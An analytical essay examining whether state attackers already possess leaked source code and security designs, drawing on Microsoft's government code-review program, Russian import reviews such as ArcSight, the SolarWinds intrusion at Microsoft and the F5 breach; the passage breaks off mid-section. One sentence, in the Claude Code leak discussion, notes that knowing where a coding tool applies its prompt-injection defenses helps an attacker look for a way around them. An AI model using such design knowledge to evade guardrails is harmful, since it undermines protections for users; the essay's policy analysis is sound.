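# Do State Attackers Already Know What a Security Leak Would Reveal?

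## The argument and the attackers it compares

Companies keep source code and security architecture private for security reasons. Source code is the human-readable text of a program. Security architecture is the design of an organization's defenses: its network layout, access rules, isolation, monitoring and hardware trust. Such material sometimes becomes public through a packaging mistake, a theft or a careless partner, and security professionals then disagree about the damage.

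After a security leak, some people argue that the defender has lost little against the strongest attackers, because intelligence services already had the material and only lesser attackers gain from it. If they are right, a company can treat a leak of its designs mainly as a crime problem; otherwise, it may have to rebuild its defenses. AI developers face the same choice, because anyone who copies their model weights, a trained model's learned numbers, can run the model.

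### The argument in four premises

The argument has four premises, the last two of which depend on the first two:

1. State intelligence services already hold the material, through review programs, theft or insiders.
2. Weaker attackers do not hold it.
3. So a public release mainly helps the weaker attackers.
4. So a public release costs the defender little against the strongest ones.

Few people have ever made all four claims together. Parts of the argument date back at least to February 2004, when some of the source code of Windows NT 4.0 and Windows 2000 appeared on the internet. Microsoft estimated that about 15 percent of the Windows code had leaked, and the files came from Mainsoft, a partner company. The security technologist Bruce Schneier considered who might want them. Schneier (2004) thought hackers would make some use of the code but not much, since nobody needed the source to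 find holes in Microsoft's products. He also wrote that "any intelligence organization worth its salt" that wanted a copy "already has it". Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, made the other half of the argument in a remark reported by Netcraft, saying that at most the leak made it "easier for a bored teenager to find the thing".

Neither offered evidence. Schneier wrote "I believe" and reasoned from what a competent service ought to manage. Both also went further than premise 3 by doubting that the leak gave much to anyone. Schneier on Security's *The Non-Security of Secrecy* extends this doubt to the physical weak points of networks, which Schneier did not think were a mystery to "bad guys" of any sort. If they are right, the release does little to help weaker attackers either.

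Others pointed out that Microsoft already shared its source code. It had shown Windows code to several governments, including China's. Russell Coker (2004), in *Microsoft Says Parts of Source Code Were Leaked*, argued that if releasing the code endangered Windows users, Microsoft should never have given it to the Chinese government. The Washington Post story that prompted his reply had quoted a different opinion from Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training group. Paller expected even a partial leak to make new zero-days more likely. These are flaws that attackers can use and that the maker does not yet know about or has not fixed. Three years later, after a break-in at the US State Department, a member of a programmers' mailing list suggested that attackers exploiting Microsoft Office had seen part of its source code. Weimer (2007), in *State Department break-in last summer*,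 did not find that surprising, because Microsoft had a program for governments, and universities and companies probably had copies too.

People have since applied this view to AI. In March 2026 the AI company Anthropic accidentally published the full source code of Claude Code, its coding tool. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) quotes a commenter as saying, "Anyone who really wanted that already had it." Outsiders can at least check the reason for this claim, which is that every user had already received the program in minified form, a compressed version of the same code that is much harder to read.

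Claims about AI secrets in general rest on less evidence. Pablo Chavez, a former Google Cloud policy executive, compared July 2024 essays by Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI's Sam Altman. He read Zuckerberg as assuming that Chinese actors were already inside American systems, and Altman as thinking that the United States could still keep them out. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, in its summary of *Ben Horowitz* (a16z, 2026), calls secrecy at Google and OpenAI "always a delusion" because the companies employ so many Chinese nationals. The firm, which is arguing for open-source AI, infers this from nationality, which is not evidence of any theft.

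### Who counts as strong and who as weak

The argument compares attackers, which requires a scale. The research organization RAND (2024) built one for a study of how AI developers could protect their model weights. It sorts attack operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by their people, time, money and existing access.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Starting position | Typical cases |
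|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; insiders have access and far fewer resources | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
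| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, state resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

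An intelligence service or state-backed group working at OC4 or OC5 is a top-tier attacker, and anyone at OC1 to OC3 is a weaker one. The classes divide a continuum, and each includes the capacities of those below it. RAND matched them with five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system at SL3, for example, can likely stop OC3 operations, but RAND said only that one could "plausibly" claim the same of SL5 and OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) later applied the same scale to the techniques behind AI systems, which can leak through conversation as well as through computers.

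RAND graded operations rather than organizations, which matters for premise 1 because the same service can spend years on one target and a few weeks on another. The leading cyber nations can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of operations ever reach OC5. Schneier's claim was about services that want a copy, and a service has to want it enough to use one of those operations to get it. Windows was an obvious candidate because it ran on a large share of the world's office computers. The network plans of a mid-sized company are a much less obvious candidate, and it would be odd to assume that every capable state already has them.

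Premise 2 also has exceptions. RAND put insiders in OC3, and a disgruntled engineer may know a design better than any foreign intelligence service. Weimer's list includes universities and companies, which are not intelligence services.

Published cases cannot show how often premise 1 is true. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A lack of reported thefts is therefore weak evidence that a design is still secret, and no evidence that it has been stolen.

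### Why a copy in a state's hands does not settle the matter

Even if premise 1 is true, premise 4 does not follow, because the loss depends on the added value of the leak, which is what the attacker gains beyond what it already had. This value is close to zero if the attacker's earlier copy was complete, current and understood. But premise 1 is also true of an attacker whose copy is three years old or covers only one component, and that attacker may learn a great deal from the leak.

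The Windows leak probably added little to what states could already get, as much because of what leaked as because of what states had. According to Seltzer (2004), in *Source Code Leak Offers Novel Security Test*, the files were portions of two products several years old. One analyst had compared the incident to capturing a Russian fighter plane from the 1950s. Many institutions held licenses to read Windows code, so a government with such a license could well have had newer and fuller files than the ones on the internet. But a leak can also be newer than a state's copy. If an intelligence service copied a company's access rules two years ago, and the company has since redesigned them, the old copy is a poor substitute for a leak of the new design.

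Premise 1 also treats state services as if they shared all their information. One agency may have the code while dozens of others, all capable of OC4 operations, do not. A public release makes the code available to all of them on the same day.

The step from premise 3 to premise 4 is also flawed. A release can *mainly* help weaker attackers and also help the strongest ones somewhat. A small gain for a group with 100 people and a year to work may harm a defender more than a large gain for a teenager.

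### What leaks, and what an attacker can do with it

Much of the disagreement comes from treating "the leak" as one thing. Leaked material can contain design knowledge, unfixed flaws, and keys or passwords, and the argument that state attackers already know what a leak would reveal is stronger for some of these than for others.

Design knowledge is knowing how a system works and how its owner defends it. Anthropic said that the Claude Code leak involved no customer data or credentials, so the leak mainly exposed design knowledge. Much of it concerned what Fortune (2026) describes as the "harness", the software around the AI model that gives it instructions for using other programs and sets its guardrails. A second commenter quoted by InfoQ said that someone who knows where the tool applies its defenses against prompt injection (hidden instructions in text that the model reads) can look for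 a way around them. Design knowledge tends to stay useful because an owner cannot quickly replace a system's architecture.

Flaws are different because source code does not come with a list of them. Somebody has to find them, and once the maker has fixed one, it no longer works against updated systems. The blog post *"Source Code Leak" is Effectively Meaningless to Endpoint Security*, written after the code of the video game Team Fortress 2 leaked, relies on this distinction. It calls the leak a "non-issue" but calls a flaw that lets strangers run code on players' machines a good reason to uninstall the game. The post also acknowledges that the leak might explain how hackers found such a flaw, which is what people who worry about leaks fear. In a comment on the Windows leak that appears in Techdirt's *So What If Windows Code Has Been Leaked?* (2004), the computer scientist Ed Felten said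 that a leak has the drawbacks of open-source software without the large community that repairs it. Schneier complained that Microsoft was making this worse because its warning letters to downloaders would scare off only the honest readers.

An attacker can use leaked keys and passwords without studying them. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated exposed credentials as a feasible way in for every class of attacker, down to OC1. But an owner who learns of the leak can replace them, which also shuts out any intelligence service that had been secretly using them. The main question is therefore how fast the owner replaced them, since it hardly matters afterwards whether a state had them first.

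Having a copy of the code is also different from understanding it or being able to use it. Claude Code ran to more than 512,000 lines in about 1,900 files. People who had the minified version already had a copy, but the leaked version added the original names, the comments and the division into modules, which InfoQ considers "a qualitatively different level of exposure". Russ Cooper, who edited a mailing list on Windows security, expected little from the 2004 leak, partly because someone would have to go through 55,000 source files to find anything new. How well someone understands a copy depends on their skill, time and tools, and even a state can understand little of the code if the files sit unread in an archive.

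Using a leaked security design is harder still. Real attacks usually combine several techniques, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, and the design helps with only some of them. An attacker who understands exactly how a company isolates its most sensitive servers still has to reach them. This supports the people who play down leaks, at least for weaker attackers. It suggests the opposite for top-tier attackers, because they already have the other capabilities they need and may lack only the design.

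### Kerckhoffs's principle

People who play down leaks often appeal to a rule that Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883. *La cryptographie militaire* listed six requirements for a military cipher, and the second was that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. This applied to the tables, code books and machines, but not to the key, which the correspondents had to be able to change at will. Kerckhoffs reasoned that an army gives its code books to many people, and the enemy may capture a copy in any battle where one of them fights, even if nobody takes a bribe. The army should therefore adopt only a method that it could teach openly in its schools and that neighboring countries could copy.

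*Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) states the principle in its modern form, which is that the security of a cryptographic system must lie in its keys alone, and designers should treat everything else as public. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". Petitcolas also concludes that the secrets in any security system should be few and easy to replace.

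This is a rule for designers. A system that follows it will stay secure after its design is published, but the rule can't be used to determine whether a particular system follows it, and a large program full of undiscovered flaws does not. The rule also doesn't imply that hiding a design is useless. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025), which mostly argues for openness, concedes that a hidden design may be harder to attack because the attacker must first work out how it functions. The mistake is to make hiding the main protection. Jonathan Wilkins defends obscurity in deployed systems as a way to slow attackers down. The legal scholar Peter Swire ties the value of secrecy to how easily an attacker can probe a system. In reply, the blog Freedom to Tinker interprets the rule as advice to be careful about which secrets one relies on.

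Having to work out a design from scratch may defeat an OC1 attacker with a few days to spare but only delay an OC4 team of 100 with a year, so the same obscurity can be worth a lot against the first and little against the second. Seltzer saw no such possibility in the Windows leak, writing, "Theres no middle ground here." In Seltzer's view, either obscurity has no security value and releasing the source destroys no security, or closed code is safer, as anyone who predicted a wave of attacks was admitting. The four-premise argument is most sensibly read as allowing for a middle ground, which means the size of the loss has to be measured for each kind of attacker.

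The principle that "the enemy knows the system" is a cautious assumption when designing a system but an optimistic one when judging a leak. If a designer assumes it wrongly, they have spent some extra effort and ended up with a sturdier system. After a leak, a company that wrongly assumes a foreign service had its plans all along will leave in place defenses whose plans the service has just read for the first time.

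## Source code shown to governments by agreement

The first premise, that state intelligence services already hold the material, is easiest to check where the company itself gave them access. In a source-code review program, a company lets a government read its code under agreed conditions. Governments ask for this because they worry that a foreign supplier, or its home country's intelligence service, has hidden something in the product. Companies agree because they want to sell to those governments. Unlike most thefts, these arrangements leave press releases and regulatory records that show fairly exactly what some states have seen.

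### How Microsoft's program works

Microsoft runs the best-known program, the Government Security Program. It announced the program in January 2003 and offered it free to national governments and international organizations (Microsoft, 2003). Members could read Windows source code, receive technical documentation, visit the company's development sites in Redmond and ask its security staff questions.

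Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Opens Source Code to Some Governments* (2003) reports that Microsoft considered more than 60 countries eligible for the program and judged them by their laws and attitudes on intellectual property. Microsoft excluded countries under a US trade embargo, such as Cuba and Iraq. A government could meet these conditions and still run a large hacking operation. Microsoft aimed the program at central agencies whose main job is security, and in some countries those agencies belong to the intelligence services or work closely with them.

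Members can read code online through a portal called Code Center Premium. Microsoft says agency staff sign in individually and have read-only access to browse and search the source code of Windows, Office, SharePoint, Exchange and SQL Server. Microsoft lists "look for or validate vulnerabilities" among the uses, so searching the code for flaws is an intended use of the program.

Members can analyze the code more thoroughly at one of Microsoft's four Transparency Centers, which are secured sites. Microsoft usually expects an agency to go through the code online before it visits. Members may still not see all the code, since Microsoft's *Government Security Program* describes the online portal as offering "select source code". The program also gives members data on threats and vulnerabilities and documentation on Microsoft's cloud services, but the only code it lists is for products Microsoft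 sells. The offer does not include the access rules or the monitoring that protect Microsoft's own network.

Microsoft does not state in its public description of the program what a visitor may take away from a center. Read-only access presumably makes it hard to copy whole products, but an analyst can still remember a badly written function and write it down after leaving.

Reading code this way is more limiting than having a copy. A reader in the portal depends on Microsoft's search tools and signs in through Microsoft's account system, so the company can presumably see which files an agency opens. Anyone with a leaked copy can run their own analysis software on it, rebuild parts of the product, and share it with colleagues without showing Microsoft what interests them. A state that has been in the program for years could therefore still gain something from a leak of the same code, though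 less than a state that had never seen it.

### Russian and Chinese access

Russia was one of the first to sign, through Atlas, an organization acting for the Federal Agency for Governmental Communication and Information, which Network Computing's *Microsoft Reveals Source Code To Russia* compares to the US National Security Agency. NATO had also signed by then. China followed on February 28, 2003, through the China Information Technology Security Certification Center (CNITSEC), and Bill Gates briefed President Jiang Zemin on the program the same day. Microsoft's (2003) announcement of the Chinese agreement says a government agency could authorize "sponsored agencies" to do information security research, so the office that signed was not necessarily the only one to benefit.

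Russia's agreement gave Atlas access to the source code of Windows XP and Windows 2000. The Russian government had arranged to read one of the two leaked products, Windows 2000, a year before the 2004 leak. Schneier guessed that any competent intelligence organization that wanted the leaked code already had it. He was at least partly right about Russia, although arranging to read the code is less than having it.

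In 2010 Microsoft and Russia extended the agreement to Windows 7, Windows Server 2008 R2, Office 2010 and SQL Server. Atlas and the Federal Security Service (FSB), Russia's main domestic security agency, could now share their conclusions from the code with other government bodies. Microsoft had commercial reasons to agree. Its president for Russia said state contracts made up 10 percent of the company's revenue there, which the market research firm IDC put at $1 billion a year. By those figures, the Russian state accounted for about $100 million a year.

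In 2016, Microsoft opened its third review center, in Beijing. Fortune (2016) reported concerns that China could use access to the source code to copy the technology or improve its spying.

It is harder to tell whether either country still has access. Microsoft says the program now includes over 40 countries and international organizations, represented by more than 100 agencies, but does not name them. When it started the program, it promised to let each government decide whether to disclose its membership. Microsoft (2025) announced an additional European Security Program in June 2025, again without identifying the older program's members.

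The best available hint about China's access is in GCN's *Microsoft halts early product access for Chinese firms*, which cites the Times of India as reporting that Microsoft had long since retired its centers there and that the last visit was in 2019. GCN's article is a clumsy rewrite of other outlets' reporting, so it is only weak evidence. Closing the centers also would not by itself have ended online access. There seems to be no public statement either way about Russia's access, but Russian state hackers took some of Microsoft's code in 2020 without relying on the agreement.

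If both countries lost their access years ago, some of what their analysts learned would still apply, because old code stays in large programs for a long time. A leak of current code would mainly show them the components that Microsoft has written since.

### Russia's import reviews

Microsoft offered its program to governments, but Russia requires foreign companies to let Russian reviewers read the source code of certain products before they can be sold there. Reuters' *More Tech Giants Are Bowing to Russian Demands for Security Secrets* (2017) described the system, drawing on Russian regulatory records and interviews with officials, executives and trade lawyers. The demands covered firewalls, antivirus programs and software containing encryption. Russia said it wanted to make sure that foreign spies had not planted backdoors, which are hidden ways into a system.

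Two Russian agencies were responsible for the source code reviews, and both rely on accredited private laboratories to read the code. The FSB, a security service, also approves sophisticated technology products for sale in Russia. The US government has accused it of taking part in the hacking of Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign and in the theft of data on 500 million Yahoo accounts. The FSB denies both accusations. The other agency, the Federal Service for Technical and Export Control (FSTEC), is a defense agency that counters cyber espionage and protects state secrets.

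The reviews became much more frequent after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and relations with the United States collapsed. FSTEC's records show reviews of 13 Western products between 1996 and 2013, less than one a year. In the three years before Reuters published its investigation, the agency carried out 28, or about nine a year.

Companies defended the reviews by pointing out that they usually took place in "clean rooms", secure facilities designed to keep anyone from copying or altering the code.

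| Company | Where Russian reviewers read the code | Conditions or reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Secure facilities under IBM's control | "Strict procedures" |
| McAfee | Company-owned premises in the United States | Certified testing laboratories |
| SAP | A secure SAP facility in Germany | Review and testing on site |
| Cisco | Independent laboratories | Small parts of the code only, which Cisco first checks for exploitable flaws |
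| Hewlett Packard Enterprise | Its own research center outside Russia | Close supervision; no code leaves |
| Symantec | Nowhere since 2016 | Considered the laboratory too close to the Russian state |

These conditions matter for premise 1. If the companies kept to them, Russia got a number of hours in which trained people could read the source code and look for mistakes, but it did not take away a copy of any of these products. It did not even see most of Cisco's code.

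Symantec decided that even this was too great a risk. It stopped using laboratories that had ties to a foreign state or earned most of their income from government-mandated testing, and so lost the approval it needed to sell some of its business products in Russia. A spokeswoman said the company did not believe Russia had tried to hack its products, so it was acting as a precaution. She also said that it did minimal business in Russia as a result of the decision. Reuters cited a forecast of $18.4 billion for the Russian information technology market that year, which helps to explain why other companies accepted the reviews.

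US officials told Reuters that they had warned companies about Russia's source-code reviews, but had no legal power to stop them unless the technology had restricted military uses or the deal violated sanctions. A former senior Commerce Department official believed that Russia was plainly looking for weaknesses to exploit. China also sometimes requires source-code reviews for imported software, and American companies let the US government audit their code under some defense contracts.

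### The ArcSight review

One of these reviews caused particular alarm because the product also protected the US military. *HP Enterprise let Russia scrutinize cyberdefense system used by Pentagon* (Schectman, Volz and Stubbs, October 2017) reported that Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) had let a Russian laboratory read the source code of ArcSight the year before. ArcSight collects activity records from servers, firewalls and individual computers, up to hundreds of thousands a second, and alerts analysts to suspicious patterns, such as a burst of failed logins. The US Army, Air Force and Navy used it, and it helped guard the network on which the Pentagon exchanges classified information.

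Echelon, a Moscow company with close ties to the Russian military, carried out the review for FSTEC at an HPE research center outside Russia. HPE supervised the review and said that no code left the building. Bruce Schneier wrote in *HP Shared ArcSight Source Code with Russians* that the Russians had received a copy, which is not what HPE or the reporters described. He does make a good point that any weakness the reviewers found would work against every ArcSight customer, not only the Pentagon.

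Greg Martin, a former security architect for ArcSight, called the review "a huge security vulnerability". Allen Pomeroy, a former ArcSight employee who had helped customers build their defenses, said that an attacker who exploited a flaw in the product might prevent it from detecting an attack at all. Even without finding a flaw, someone who knows precisely how a monitoring tool identifies suspicious activity can try to act in ways it won't detect.

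Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, who had worried about new zero-days after the Windows leak in 2004, was less worried about ArcSight because an attacker with a flaw in it would still have to get past firewalls and other defenses to reach the military systems where it ran. This offers little reassurance when the attacker is an intelligence service that already has ways into many networks.

The Pentagon could not have reacted quickly. Its logistics agency wrote in April 2017 that ArcSight was so deeply embedded that the agency could not consider competitors without overhauling its existing systems. No contract specifically required HPE to disclose the review, and the agency that maintains the military's networks said HPE had not told it about the review.

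HPE told the reporters that the Russian review had discovered no "backdoor vulnerabilities", and declined to elaborate. A backdoor is put there on purpose by a developer or intruder. A review is more likely to find ordinary programming mistakes, and HPE did not discuss whether Echelon found any. The new head of the division at ArcSight's next owner, the British company Micro Focus, said that such reviews were no longer taking place.

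The next day, Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator and a former hacker at the National Security Agency, called the disclosures "problematic" (Reuters, *White House Official Warns U.S. Tech Companies Against Doing This*, 2017). Joyce was more worried about intellectual property than about attacks, and asked whether Chinese competitors would adopt features from the code that companies had to show in China. That ranking is notable given his background, though he was speaking about foreign demands in general and may have known things about ArcSight that he could not discuss at a public event.

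### The American disclosure law

Congress responded in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019. Section 1655 does not forbid companies to show their code to foreign governments. It forbids the Department of Defense to buy information technology, cybersecurity products, industrial control systems or weapon systems from a company that has not disclosed certain facts. As Federal Register (2024) explains, companies must report:

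- whether they have let, or must let, any foreign government review the code of a noncommercial product developed for the department;
- whether they have let, or must let, a government on a special list of countries review the source code of any product that the department uses or intends to use;
- whether they hold or have sought an export license for products containing code custom-developed for the department's noncommercial systems.

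If the Secretary of Defense finds that a disclosure reveals a risk to national security systems, the secretary must act to reduce that risk and can attach conditions to the purchase. The law would therefore have addressed the gap that the ArcSight affair exposed, as long as Russia was on the list.

The Department of Defense did not publish a proposed rule to implement the law until November 15, 2024. Crowell & Moring's *Six Years in the Making, DoD Releases Proposed Rule Requiring Disclosure* (2024) attributes the delay to unspecified "technical issues" that held up the work from May 2019 until mid-2024. The rule would look back to August 2013 and cover ordinary commercial products as well as custom ones. The department expected it to affect about 12,400 bidders a year. The rule would exempt open-source software, presumably because foreign governments, like everyone else, can already read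 it.

The law firm noticed that the proposal did not define "review", so a company might have to report a foreign government that had the right to look at its code once, on the company's own device, and never did. In SIIA's *Multi-association comments regarding DFARS Case 2018–D064 Disclosure of Information Regarding Foreign Obligations* (2025), five trade associations argued that the rule extended the law from foreign governments to foreign persons, so that a company would have to report code reviews by its own US-based engineers who were not citizens. They also warned that some companies would break foreign laws or confidentiality terms by complying.

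The lawmakers who negotiated the act had encouraged an exemption for minor reviews under restricted access, and the associations proposed exempting any review that met at least one of eight criteria. These included reviewers seeing less than 2 percent of the code, using no recording devices, or working at a facility the vendor controls. The facility criterion alone would have exempted HPE from reporting the ArcSight review, which took place at its own research center. The associations reasoned that compromise is highly unlikely in such cases. This is true of the theft of a copy, but the location of a review makes little difference to what a skilled reader can learn from the code while there.

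The comment period closed on January 14, 2025, and no final rule appears to have followed. Eight years after Congress passed the law, the Pentagon probably still has no systematic record of which of its products' source code foreign governments have read. Without that record, it is hard to judge how much a leak would add to what a foreign state has already seen.

### Whether reading code leads to attacks

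A review helps an attacker only if the reviewers find a flaw or learn something useful about the design, and pass it to people who attack networks before the maker fixes it. Those people must then turn it into a working attack and get it to a target.

There is good evidence for the first step. Echelon's directors wrote in a 2014 paper that they had found vulnerabilities in half of the Russian and foreign software they reviewed. Britain has a longer record of reviewing code from Huawei, a Chinese company whose equipment British phone networks used. In 2010 Huawei opened an evaluation center in Banbury, where staff with British security clearances read its code. A board led by British officials later oversaw the work. In 2019 the board reported that the center had told British operators about several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues in the previous year. The board blamed poor engineering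 and did not think the Chinese state had caused them.

For years the British center could not confirm that the code it was reading was the code Huawei had used to build the equipment in British networks, because Huawei's build process was too disorderly to reproduce. A foreign government that reads code in a clean room has the same problem if it can't rebuild the product there, and may be studying a slightly different version from the one its targets run.

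The accounts conflict on the second step. Alexey Markov, Echelon's president and majority owner, told the reporters that the company must report any vulnerability to the Russian government, but only after it has alerted the developer and received permission. FSTEC confirmed that laboratories inform developers first and then submit a report to a state database of threats. If the laboratories always follow this order, the developer can repair each flaw before the state learns of it. However, customers often take months to install a repair, and a state with early, detailed knowledge has an advantage during that time. Outsiders also cannot check whether a laboratory reports everything it finds.

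American diplomats suspected something similar in China. In a 2009 cable that WikiLeaks published the following year, they connected CNITSEC, the Chinese signatory to Microsoft's program, with Topsec, a private security company that had employed a well-known hacker. They saw a strong possibility that China was using private-sector talent to strengthen its offensive operations. The cable shows a plausible way that reading Windows code could have led to attacks on Windows users, but it does not identify any attack that happened this way.

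No confirmed attack has been publicly traced to a government source-code review. None of the officials who spoke to Reuters in June 2017 could name a hack or a case of spying that a Russian review had made possible. When Reuters asked again about ArcSight, none of its sources, who included six former intelligence officials, knew of one either.

That should lower the estimate of the harm somewhat, because these reviews went on for two decades and many people were looking for trouble. It should not lower it very far, because a defender who discovers a zero-day attack can study the flaw but usually can't learn from it how the attacker found it. An analyst who spotted the flaw in a clean room would leave the same traces as one who found it by studying the shipped program, so even a thorough investigation could rarely tell them apart. A service that had used a review in this way would also be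 careful not to reveal it.

### Early warnings about flaws

The closest thing to a documented harm from formal sharing involves descriptions of flaws, not source code. Through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), Microsoft tells makers of security software about flaws in its products before it tells the public, so they can prepare protections for their customers. An attacker who obtains such a notice does not have to find the flaw, which is the hardest part of the work.

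In the summer of 2025, hackers broke into dozens of government agencies and corporations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. Microsoft at least partly blamed China, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here*. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reported that the company had investigated whether a leak from MAPP, its early-warning program, led to the attacks. Microsoft then restricted the warnings for members in countries that require companies to report vulnerabilities to their governments, including China. According to FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), this was not the first such incident. GCN mentions a 2021 case in which Chinese participants allegedly leaked information about Microsoft's Exchange email server before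 a worldwide hacking campaign.

The public evidence in the SharePoint case amounts to a suspicion, which Microsoft took seriously enough to change its rules. Members of the Government Security Program can also read SharePoint's source code, but nobody has publicly connected that access with the attacks.

If the suspicion is right, it gives premise 1 limited support. A Chinese Microsoft partner that must report flaws to its government gives that government some of the most useful material there is, and the government would have learned nothing more about those flaws from a public leak of SharePoint's source code. But the advantage lasts only until customers install the fix, and a state that relied on such notices would know no more about the rest of SharePoint than before.

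### When a government's copy leaks

Sharing source code with governments can also cause a leak. In January 2012 hackers published evidence that they had source code from Symantec. Schneier (2012), in *Stealing Source Code*, predicted that the company's biggest problem would be embarrassment. A reader commenting on the post passed on a claim that the hackers had copied the code from a government server in India. If so, a review arrangement would have exposed the company's secret code, and weaker attackers would have obtained it from a state that was supposed to protect it.

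Later that month Symantec said that the code came from a 2006 break-in to its own network. The claim about the Indian server remains unproven, and it is poor evidence that governments lose the code they receive.

Sharing source code is risky because every additional copy must be protected. Another comment on Schneier's post quotes the privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian as saying that, because of export controls, the National Security Agency had the source code of all American-made security and communications products for businesses. The remark is secondhand and probably too sweeping, but governments can collect copies through ordinary regulation, even from companies that would never join a review program. Clean rooms reduce the risk because a laboratory that reads ArcSight's code at HPE's own research center has no copy to lose, although its engineers may remember some of what they read.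 Mainsoft did have a copy of the Windows code, and the code leaked onto the internet from that copy in 2004.

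## Source code and designs taken by state hackers and insiders

A review program covers only the code a company has agreed to show. A state that wants the rest has to steal it or get it from an employee. Thefts are a good test of the first premise because breaking into a large technology company takes time and skilled people, and an intelligence service has little reason to do it for code it already has.

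### The SolarWinds hackers at Microsoft

The Texas company SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that administrators use to monitor their networks. In 2020 hackers hid malicious code in updates for Orion, and about 18,000 customers installed them. In April 2021 the US government attributed the operation to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR. Microsoft, one of those customers, published two accounts of what the hackers did in its network and did not name a country in either.

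According to Microsoft's final account, the hackers first viewed a file in a source repository (a store of code and its earlier versions) in late November 2020. Microsoft noticed unusual activity in December and secured the affected accounts, ending their access after a few weeks. The hackers kept trying to get back in until early January 2021.

Their search terms suggest they were mainly looking for passwords and keys, which programmers sometimes leave in code by mistake. Microsoft forbids this and runs automated tools to catch it. After the intrusion, it checked the current and older versions of the code and found no working credentials for its live systems.

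In nearly all the repositories they opened, the hackers viewed only a few files, which they had found by searching. They accessed more of a small number of repositories, in some cases downloading code. Those repositories held small parts of three products: Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service; Intune, which companies use to manage employees' laptops and phones; and Exchange, its email server. The Azure parts included code for security and identity, which covers how the service decides who may sign in. The hackers probably targeted this code deliberately, since they were known for forging the digital tokens that prove a user has signed in. They never reached all the repositories for any one product, and they did not see the vast majority of Microsoft's code.

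Microsoft had already said on December 31, 2020, that "viewing source code isn't tied to elevation of risk". It said that its threat models, which describe what attackers may know and do, "assume that attackers have knowledge of source code". Microsoft explained that it lets its own staff read one another's code, much as open-source programmers do, and so does not rely on secrecy to protect its products.

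This policy follows Kerckhoffs's principle, and Microsoft's reason for it is partly persuasive. If many employees can read the code, a foreign service needs to recruit only one of them. But Microsoft still fixes a great many flaws in its products every year, and someone who reads the code may find some of them first. Microsoft also made its claim about risk when it had reported only that the hackers viewed code. Seven weeks later it disclosed that they had downloaded code too, and it neither repeated the claim nor withdrew it.

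### What Russia could already read

Russia had arranged to read Microsoft code long before 2020, but its agreements do not seem to have covered all the stolen components, which would help explain the theft.

| Code the hackers reached in 2020 | On Microsoft's published list for the Government Security Program | Named in Russia's 2003 or 2010 agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Azure components | No, documentation only | No |
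| Intune components | No | No |
| Exchange components | Yes | No |

Russia had no publicly known right to read any of the three. Its agreements covered Windows, Office and SQL Server, which customers install on their own machines, while Azure and Intune run on Microsoft's computers. So the first premise was probably false for this code in the autumn of 2020. If someone had leaked Azure's identity code that October, the leak would have given Russian intelligence part of what it was about to break in to get.

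Two other explanations would weaken that conclusion. One is rivalry between agencies. Atlas and the FSB were free to share what they learned from the code with the SVR, a separate service, but Russian services do not always cooperate. In 2016 the security firm CrowdStrike found two Russian groups in the network of the Democratic National Committee. Both had stolen the same passwords, and CrowdStrike saw no sign that either knew about the other. The SVR might therefore steal code that another Russian agency could already read. If this happens often, the fact that one Russian agency has the code is weak evidence that any particular group of Russian hackers can use it.

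The other explanation is that taking the code required little extra effort. The hackers had broken into SolarWinds to reach thousands of organizations, and they were already inside Microsoft when they searched its repositories. The theft shows that they thought the code was worth a look, but not that they would have mounted an operation just to get it.

However, Microsoft disclosed in March 2024 that the same group had used information from stolen company emails to get into some of its source repositories again. What the hackers learned in 2020 had evidently not given them all they wanted.

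### The F5 breach

The hackers who broke into F5 seem to have put much more effort into getting code. The company's BIG-IP products sit between the internet and an organization's servers, where they distribute traffic, act as firewalls and control who may log in. Its customers include government agencies and 85 percent of the Fortune 500. A flaw in BIG-IP can let an attacker into the networks behind it, so its code is worth more to a spy than the code of most business software.

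In F5's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors dated October 15, the company said it had learned on August 9 that a "highly sophisticated nation-state threat actor" was in its systems. The US Justice Department had approved a delay in telling the public. F5 described the access as long-term but gave no start date. Insurance Journal's *Hackers Had Been Lurking in Cyber Firm F5 Systems Since 2023* (2025) reports, citing people F5 had briefed, that the hackers got in during late 2023, which would mean they had access for more than a year and a half before F5 found out. SecurityWeek reports that F5 told customers the hackers had been in its systems for at least 12 months.

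The people F5 briefed also said the hackers had entered through F5's own software, which its staff had left exposed to the internet, contrary to the guidelines F5 gives its customers. The hackers then moved to the company's virtual machines and did almost nothing for more than a year. Companies often delete their activity logs after about that long because storing them is expensive, so an intruder who waits can still be there after the record of the break-in has been deleted.

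The hackers reached the environment where F5 develops BIG-IP and the platform where its engineers keep their notes. They took three kinds of material:

- portions of the BIG-IP source code;
- information about flaws that F5 had not yet disclosed and was still working on;
- configuration or implementation details for a small percentage of customers.

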